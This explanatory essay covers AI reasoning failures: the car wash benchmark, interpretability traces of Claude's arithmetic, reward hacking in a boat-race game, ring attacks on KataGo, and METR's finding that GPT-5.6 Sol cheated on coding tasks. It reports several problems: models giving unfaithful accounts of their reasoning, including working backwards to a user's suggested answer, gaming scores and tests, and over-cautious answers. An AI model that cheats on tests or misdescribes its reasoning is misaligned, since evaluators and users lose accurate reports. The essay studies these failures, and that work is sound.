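Here $p_A$ is how often the model chooses the more demanding action when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ is how often it does so when the requirement is gone. A model with perfect judgement scores 1 − 0 = 1, while one that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it answers every question of the original kind correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

| Model | Demanding action, requirement applies | Demanding action, requirement gone | Selectivity |
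|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

All ten models tested, including the five not listed here, acted on a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6, which answered the car wash question correctly every time, never missed a requirement. But in 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the demanding action even after the requirement was removed.

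Selectivity counts both errors equally, though they may have very different consequences. Someone who drives to fetch a lamp wastes a little petrol, whereas someone who walks to the car wash doesn't get the car washed. A cautious adviser could reasonably prefer the first error. But if a model has that preference, its right answers are weak evidence that it noticed the requirement, because caution alone would produce many of them.

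Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human score is inflated because they used the same ratings to select the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters agreed on the right action in each version. This rule meant that the raters' selectivity could not be lower than 0.6, almost exactly GPT-5.4's score. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the best models are better or worse than people who had no part in choosing the questions.

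CORE-100 found the car wash mistake in other questions too. In the 16 scenarios where something had to be present, the models chose the right action 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of requirement. GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. One question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

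A model that grades other models' answers can also make the opposite error. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When the instructions mentioned a scenario's original requirement, GPT-5.4 marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to versions without that requirement. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, it made no mistakes.

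### Fixes that fade

In February, Jo found an instruction that seemed to solve the problem. It told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to use STAR, a method for answering job interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result in order. The model then recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs, up from none. Telling the model the car's location helped much less.

Whether the model answered correctly seems to have depended on the "task" step. In all 17 right answers, it described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written a sentence about moving the car, "drive" is a more likely continuation.

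The improvement disappeared when Jo (2026) put the same instruction into a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports tests of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. With the short STAR prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 runs. Jo then used a prompt of more than 60 lines, from a program that coaches people for job interviews, which included the same STAR steps among many other instructions. The model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user's profile and in 6 of 20 with another's.

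According to Jo, instructions such as "Lead with specifics" led the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, pointed out that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. This explanation fits how language models produce text, since reasoning that comes after an answer can't influence it. But the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep its answers short, and Jo didn't test these instructions separately. Jo also didn't try Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so the newer model may not have needed STAR to answer correctly.

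Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of questions in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, a paper from July. They use the term *salience bias* for the tendency to calculate with prominent details while overlooking what the task requires. They wrote 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, with an average of six irrelevant numbers each. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker will need to carry 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel, although the sand would run out of the bottom. In another, a shopper asks how much change to expect when paying at a supermarket with game tokens from an amusement park.

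Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, but it rejected the impossible plan only 54.8% of the time. Eight models rejected it less than 30% of the time, and the models did worse when a request contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues point out that these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote the requests and selected ones that fooled strong models.

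Sometimes a model recognised the problem early but planned the impossible task anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of its answers. Wu and colleagues took such answers from four models and asked the same models about the bare fact, without the story and the numbers. The models then correctly rejected the impossible idea more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it. This conclusion is sound for these answers, though hardly surprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with answers that never mentioned it, so in those cases the models may have lacked the knowledge.

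The models rejected far more plans when instructed to check first whether the plan was physically possible. GLM-5.1's rejection rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 13.4% to 42.5%. However, every plan in the set was impossible, so a model that rejected every request would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the instruction improved the models' judgement or just made them more likely to reject any plan.

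Li and colleagues could separate these two effects by testing instructions on both versions of each CORE-100 scenario. They told four models to think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction raised selectivity by more than chance could explain. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps produced that gain, which was just 0.04.

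Listing conditions had looked much better on the Heuristic Override Benchmark, where it raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered the model's selectivity by 0.04. Li and colleagues can't say exactly why, because the two benchmarks differ in wording, format and scoring. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, did more harm. With it, DeepSeek R1 chose the demanding action 31 percentage points more often when it was unnecessary, but did almost as well as before when it was necessary, so a test with only the original versions would have missed the damage.

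These results are compatible with Jo's success with the short STAR prompt. Without instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car wash question wrong in every run, whereas three of the four models that Li and colleagues tested already recognised more than 90% of the real requirements, so they had little room to improve. But the results mean that an instruction that corrects one famous mistake may not improve a model's judgement in general.

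### After the question became famous

Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist quoted by IBM, said people can no longer use the car wash question to trick models because models have learned it from the internet. Later polls by Opper suggest her claim was at least premature. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of the 49 models that voted chose walking. In a smaller poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. GPT-5.4 Mini chose walking on the grounds that getting into the car, starting it and parking would take longer.

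The question's fame has still made a right answer less informative. In another poll by Opper, Sonar Pro chose driving and described the "AI car wash test" in its explanation, including the usual reasons why models fail it. A model that found the answer on the internet may not have noticed the requirement on its own. The gift card question would help here too, since a model that had memorised "drive" would get it wrong. *BrainBench* (2026) collects many brainteasers instead of relying on a single question, and its first category covers questions of the car wash type. But Li and colleagues point out that it scores each question in isolation, so it can't detect a model that is simply cautious.

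It is unclear how well the newest models do. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (September 2026) still says that state-of-the-art models "frequently answer walk", but none of the studies above tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, both available by then. Since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on questions about presence, the newest models probably get the original question right most of the time. It is harder to guess whether they also recognise when the car isn't needed.

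The September paper proposes to solve the problem with explicit rules instead. One rule is that only a car wash can wash a car, and another is that the car must be in the same place as whatever washes it. A program can then work backwards from the goal, as MYCIN did, and deduce that the car has to move. The deduction is valid, but the first rule is false, because people also wash cars at home with a bucket. The programmer would have to add that exception, and then others, as with McCarthy's rule about cholera.

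Many researchers use the term *jagged intelligence* for this mixture of impressive abilities and elementary mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, introduced it in 2024. One of his examples was that models able to solve complex math problems could still claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In 2023, researchers studying management consultants who used AI had described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI could do some tasks well but not others that seemed about as difficult. Models' abilities are uneven compared with what people find easy, which is one reason people predict models' mistakes so poorly.

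Newer models can be jagged on other tasks. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four models tried to drive a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of traffic cones in a car park. The models received pictures from a camera and sent commands for steering and speed. GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had up to three attempts each, and none got past halfway. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command, so even a sensible command could arrive too late.

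## Addition in Claude: right answers and a wrong account of them

The models that recommended walking to the car wash gave reasons for a wrong answer, but a model can also give a right answer and then describe a method it didn't use. Researchers at Anthropic found a simple case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

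Children learn this method at school. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation that produced the 95 and found that Claude had used a different method.

### Two paths to 95

The model worked on the sum along two paths at once. One estimated its size, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "a sum near 92". The other used only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5.

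Neither result is enough alone, but together they can give an exact answer. For example, if the estimate narrows the sum to between 87 and 96 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The answer can therefore be exact even when the estimate is off by several units.

In the school method, a child can't finish adding the tens until they know whether the ones produce a carry. The researchers found no carrying step in the model. Its estimate uses both numbers in full, so it already includes any extra ten that a child would carry. However, the model has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as many people have.

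"Two paths" is a simplification. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes another path whose precision is between that of the other two.

### Tracing and testing the paths

A single unit inside a language model is usually involved in many unrelated tasks, which makes it hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using units that are easier to understand, which they call features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but on average only about 235 were active at a time. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the answer, then dropped the weakest connections to produce a diagram of the main steps.

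To find out what the features for addition do, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted when each feature was active. A feature for "a sum near 92" makes a diagonal band, while one for "6 plus 9" makes a regular grid of points. The researchers used the plots to correct some of their earlier mistakes. From ordinary text, they had thought the "6 plus 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5.

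The diagram describes the imitation, which could get the same results as Claude in a different way. The researchers therefore suppressed groups of features in Claude itself while it was adding 36 and 59.

| Features suppressed | Claude's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The model would get 98 if it added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9, but then suppressing "ends in 9" should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, and it answered 91. The stronger evidence is that disturbing the last digits left the estimate of size mostly intact, and disturbing the estimate did not change the last digits. If the tens had depended on a carry, a change in the ones should have affected the tens too.

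The "6 plus 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model was predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the model has a general way of adding and hasn't just memorised "36 + 59 = 95".

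The method takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws information from at each point, so it can't explain how a citation leads the model to add. The imitation also fails to reproduce some of what the model does, and the missing part could include undiscovered steps. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The evidence that the model uses the two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doesn't carry digits. Other researchers have found similar combinations of rough size and exact digits in other language models.

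### Why training leads to this method

Training scores a model's next-token predictions, not the method behind them, so a method that children never learn does as well as the one taught in school if both give the same answers.

A simple calculation shows why two partial methods might be easier to learn than one complete procedure. Suppose a model has learned only that the answer has two digits, and gives all 90 possibilities the same probability. Its penalty is $-\ln(1/90)$, or about 4.5. If it learns to find the last digit, nine possibilities remain and the penalty falls to 2.2. If it instead learns to narrow the answer to a range of ten numbers, the penalty falls to 2.3. With both skills, it falls to zero. Each skill helps without the other, whereas working out that there is a 1 to carry hardly helps a model that can't yet add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues studied only the finished model,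 so this is only a possible explanation of how it learned to add.

The structure of the network also limits which methods it can learn. A feature adds up what it receives from each number and becomes active if the total passes a threshold, $t$. Suppose the first number, $x$, contributes $a(x)$ and the second, $y$, contributes $b(y)$. A feature that detects sums of 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3:

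$$a(1)+b(4) > t \qquad\text{and}\qquad a(2)+b(3) > t$$

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

$$[a(1)+b(3)] + [a(2)+b(4)] > 2t$$

At least one of the brackets must be greater than $t$, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore can't go directly from the two numbers to their sum. It needs intermediate features for particular combinations, such as "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8", which then activate a feature for "ends in 5".

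Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing sums "in its head". People who explain how to add 36 and 59 nearly always mention carrying the 1, so a model that has learned to predict such explanations will mention it too, however it did the sum. Claude's explanation proves that the answer is 95, but misdescribes how Claude got there.

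If the model had written out the steps before answering, the carried 1 could have helped produce the answer. Writing out steps matters more in longer calculations. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* explains that multiplying large numbers requires carrying digits and keeping partial products to add up later. More complex problems are also less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

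### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

A much smaller model shows more clearly how a skill can form from examples. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained one on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. A conventional program solved a million random boards. Bhatia wrote each solution as 16 symbols for the starting board, then the number of the tile to move at each step, then a full stop. The model learned to predict the next symbol in these solutions. It started with no knowledge of the game, and most of its early moves were impossible.

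After training, it solved 2,998 of 3,000 scrambled boards it hadn't seen. In 2,996 cases it made exactly the moves the conventional program would have made. It can't have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

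The choice of training boards probably caused this. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards probably included none that close. But every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from the end. The model could solve such a board when it came after a long series of moves, but not when it was the starting position. What the model had learned depended on how it reached a position as well as on where the tiles were.

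A player who understood the aim of the puzzle wouldn't have this problem. Bhatia points out that people fail on the hard boards, not the easy ones. The result also shows how little one can infer about a method from its output, since the model matched the conventional program move for move in nearly every test without having learned a procedure that works on every board. Adding easy boards to the training data might well correct this fault, but someone would first have to notice it, which is harder with a large language model because its training data is harder to survey.

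### Does a chain of thought show how a model reached its answer?

Claude described its addition after it had answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer and often makes it more accurate. Even so, when Lindsey and colleagues examined three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, only one was clearly a better guide to what the model had done than a description given afterwards.

In that example, the model needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was working out the square root of 64, and the tracing showed that it was. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation and concluded that it was probably guessing, though they couldn't rule out a calculation their method had missed.

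In the third and most troubling example, the model again had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though it is about 0.755 with the angle in radians. The written calculation appears to lead to the user's answer, but the model had worked backwards from it. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, which confirms that these features helped to produce it.

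Lindsey and colleagues also changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning always ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, it always reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing. The same model's written reasoning can therefore reflect its computation on a problem it can solve but hide it on one it can't. The researchers studied only three examples, and chose them partly because they had a good idea of what they would find, so the results can't show how common either kind of reasoning is.

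Even when the text does influence the answer, readers may misunderstand how. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 people with university degrees on chains of thought that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote while solving easy arithmetic problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Participants had to say which one of the four, if deleted, would make the model replace the target with a sentence that had a different meaning. As a hint, they saw how the new sentence would begin.

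One problem was about a man called James who runs 60-metre sprints. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have started to plan what to find first. The earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres is an obvious choice, but deleting it made no difference.

The participants were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Taking longer over a question didn't help, nor did a background in science or experience with AI. At least half of the participants chose the same answer on half of the 50 questions, but that answer was right on only 40% of these. Participants averaged 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% on Qwen3-32B's, which is worse than guessing.

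Levy and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't take such texts at face value as explanations. The result supports that, but the test defines influence narrowly. The length of the sprints was also in the original problem, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted one mention of it. A fact can be essential to an answer even though no single sentence containing it is. The study therefore doesn't show that the calculations in a chain of thought have no effect on the answer. It also didn't compare these texts with people's writing. Readers might do just as badly at guessing which sentence in a student's notes prompted the next one.

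Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and Claude 3.5 Haiku came out before long chains of thought were common. These results can't show whether newer models' reasoning is a better or worse guide to their answers.

### People's reasons for their own choices

People also give confident but wrong accounts of their own reasoning. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it.

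Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, not by observing what went on in their minds. In several experiments, outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation guessed the same reasons the participants gave. Claude's account of its addition is similar, because an outsider guessing how somebody added 36 and 59 would probably also mention carrying the 1. Claude's account also fits Minsky's view that people put their thoughts into logical form afterwards.

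But the shoppers were wrong about an influence they hadn't noticed. Claude was wrong about the kind of deliberate procedure that people can describe best. Someone who uses the school method has to keep the carried 1 in mind, so they can usually report it correctly, though they are less able to explain the smaller steps, such as how "6 + 9" brought 15 to mind.

The shoppers' mistake came from general ideas about why people prefer one product to another, which are often right about the person who holds them. Claude's mistake came from descriptions of how people add, which are accurate about people but not about Claude. Training it on more human explanations of arithmetic would therefore make its account more fluent but no more accurate.

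A model's account is easier to check than a person's in one respect. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't remove the effect of position from one shopper's mind and ask for the same choice again, so they had to infer the effect from the choices of many shoppers. Researchers can run the same sum through a model as often as they like and suppress a different feature each time. But according to Anthropic, in 2025 it took a few hours to understand what the tracing had found, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

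## A boat race and a Go program: two ways to look senseless

Claude's odd way of adding did no harm because training had rewarded correct sums, which were what people wanted. But people often can't express exactly what they want as a score, and a program trained on a poor substitute may become very good at the wrong thing. A program with the right aim can also act absurdly because it misjudges its situation. These two failures can look alike, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

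### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a computer game about a boat race. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play by trial and error, with this score as its reward. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

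The program found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, and it didn't finish the race. Yet it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

The comparison with people is a little unfair, since most of them were presumably trying to win the race. Someone paid for every point who didn't care about racing might also have ended up in the lagoon.

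OpenAI doesn't give the game's point values, but invented ones can show why circling might score more than racing. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each and takes 200 seconds to complete, and scoring stops when the boat crosses the line or after 300 seconds. A boat that races and hits every target scores 400 points. A boat that circles for the full 300 seconds, hitting three targets every 10 seconds, scores 900. The obvious fix, a 600-point bonus for finishing, would make a perfect race worth 1,000 points, but the best plan would then be to circle for 100 seconds, scoring 300 points, and race for the other 200 seconds, for a total of 1,300.

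The boat's behaviour was therefore coherent, because it fitted a single ranking in which more points were better than fewer, and fires and collisions mattered only if they reduced the score. Like the woman who paid a penny for each swap of drinks, the boat kept ending up where it had started, but it gained points on every lap. The program need not have had any idea of a score. Training made it more likely to repeat whatever had earned points, and the reward didn't depend on its knowing that it was in a race.

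DeepMind (2020) uses the same example to explain reward shaping, which means giving a program some reward for intermediate steps so that it learns a task more easily. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the extra rewards have a special form, called potential-based. The designer assigns every state of the game $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the boat's distance along the course, and rewards each move by the change in that value. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a lap that starts and ends in state $s_0$ earns

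$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots+[\Phi(s_0)-\Phi(s_{n-1})]=0$$

Every value is added once and subtracted once, so the boat loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. But under the real scoring, each lap of the lagoon earned the points for three targets.

OpenAI suggested other remedies, such as having the program imitate human players, most of whom would head for the finish, or having people rate some of its attempts. Another was to train the program on many similar games, so that it could learn that the point of a race is usually to finish. OpenAI recognised that this could fail too. If the training games gave only a small penalty for leaving the road, the program might treat leaving the road as unimportant even when the stakes were much higher.

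### KataGo and the ring

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, so a good player has to judge which groups are in danger.

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position. A search then explores possible continuations, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Unlike the boat, KataGo had the right aim, because its training rewarded it for winning, which is what people want from a Go program.

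In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary made only legal moves and had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could use KataGo's network to predict replies while planning. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained another adversary, which learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring.

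The adversary won nearly every game against KataGo's network alone. It still won most games when KataGo searched far more deeply than it needed to beat the best human players.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because they come from only 50 games each. But searching 10 million positions can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so an even deeper search isn't a practical defence.

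The adversary is a terrible Go player. *Human games*, a page from the same project, reports that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and produced little more than a way of exploiting one opponent's mistake.

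In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

A person who knows the trick can use it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the research team's Go expert, was the first to do so, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). After studying the adversary's games, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players later used the trick against several more programs.

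Go players had been using KataGo to practise and to analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness before. The weakness is easy to understand once someone points it out, but large rings of this kind rarely occur in games between people.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network judges large groups by a local method that fails on rings. Each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so the network may have to count the empty points around a large group by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a line of stones or a shape with branches, but in a ring a total can travel all the way round, and the network may count the same empty points again. It might then judge a ring with five empty points next to it to be as safe as one with ten.

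Wang and colleagues found some signs of this problem inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, which was enough to break the ring. KataGo's internal numbers were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but in the 26th a few sets of them differed sharply. Later training on rings changed the same sets of numbers. This helps locate the problem, though it doesn't show that the network is counting empty points twice.

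Searching can't fully make up for a bad estimate, because the search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Similarly, MYCIN followed correct steps to bad advice about cholera because it lacked an important fact. KataGo's search, however, can sometimes find the mistake by looking far enough ahead to reach the capture, which is probably why the adversary won less often when KataGo searched more positions.

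### Three attempts at a cure

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an opponent was already setting up the trick. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that searched only 32 positions per move. But after the adversary trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The adversary was still capturing rings, in a slightly different way.

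Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo, which had practised on more ring positions, and tried two defences of their own. First, they spent nine rounds training a KataGo network to beat the latest adversary, then training the adversary to beat the improved network. Second, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can combine information from distant parts of the board more directly. If local counting caused the whole problem, this program should have judged rings correctly.

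| Program under attack | Positions it searched per move | Win rate of a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the fixes held up. The transformer program's defeat also suggests that local counting can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play. A program that plays only against itself seldom has to defend a threatened ring, because its opponent has the same blind spot and doesn't attack rings. But they didn't test this, and a different or much deeper network might still do better.

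The repairs did make the programs harder to beat. After the arms race, another new adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The repaired programs also nearly always beat the attacks they had trained against. They struggled with variations, such as a larger ring or a smaller group of stones inside it. To a person, these variations look much the same and are about equally easy to defend against. Training each adversary also took far more computation than training the defence against it, which limited how many kinds of attack the program could practise on.

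One new attack led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. This attack didn't involve rings, so a repair for rings alone would not have been enough.

### Superhuman on average

In Scientific American, Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Programs may have improved in the worst cases since May 2024, when the newest network in these tests appeared, but the tests can't show whether they have.

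A more recent match gives evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one in Seoul, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. He started with two extra stones, an advantage of about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that he chose this handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead, and neither report mentions a ring. His win was still a surprise, because many experts had thought that winning a single game would be a success, and some analysts believed a player might need six extra stones.

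Shin said afterwards that the program's weakness was being "too perfect", because it didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. A human player who starts at a disadvantage may try a doubtful move, hoping the opponent answers it badly. KataGo learned mostly from games against an equally strong opponent that would probably have punished such a move. Caution that seems excessive against a person could therefore have been sensible in training.

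Comparing KataGo's games with the boat race suggests a way to tell a mistaken belief from a mistaken aim. More search reduced KataGo's mistakes, because judging positions more accurately helped it win. More training would probably just have made the boat circle more efficiently, because it needed a different reward. KataGo's mistake is also systematic, so an opponent can plan to exploit it.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

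A language model's score can also rise in ways its testers didn't intend. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, met this problem in June when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

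GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's standard setup than any other public model METR had tested. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the rules of the task. METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
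| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The same attempts can produce very different success rates depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, completes two properly, cheats on five and fails the other three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 40%, but it is based on only five attempts.

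METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far longer than METR's tasks can measure reliably. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate a model that was able to do the task honestly. METR relied on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

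Like the boat, GPT-5.6 Sol did well by the measure but failed to do what the people who chose the measure wanted. But OpenAI knew exactly what reward the boat had received, while METR didn't trace GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating to a particular reward in training. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions and the test setup can affect how often a model cheats. The most important difference is that a language model can read a task's instructions, whereas the boat had no information about what its makers intended.

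### Would an intelligent machine notice?

Well before language models could do long tasks, people were arguing about whether a more intelligent machine would avoid such failures. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, criticises thought experiments in which a machine follows a well-meant aim to a horrible result. In one, a computer that aims to maximise human pleasure connects everyone to a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. In another, it alters people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

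Loosemore argues that these stories contradict themselves. A machine that could impose such a plan on the whole world would have to be extremely intelligent. It would know that some of its concepts are vague, that its information may be out of date, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it sometimes has to stop reasoning before considering everything relevant. So when its programmers protested that they had never meant it to drug anybody, it should seriously consider that it might have made a mistake.

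Loosemore writes that the story works only if the machine replies "I don't care". He thinks this reply depends on a hidden assumption, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, a machine may be uncertain about the world, but once it has reached a conclusion, no outside evidence can make it question its reasoning. A machine that knew it was fallible could not accept the doctrine without contradiction. Loosemore expects such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

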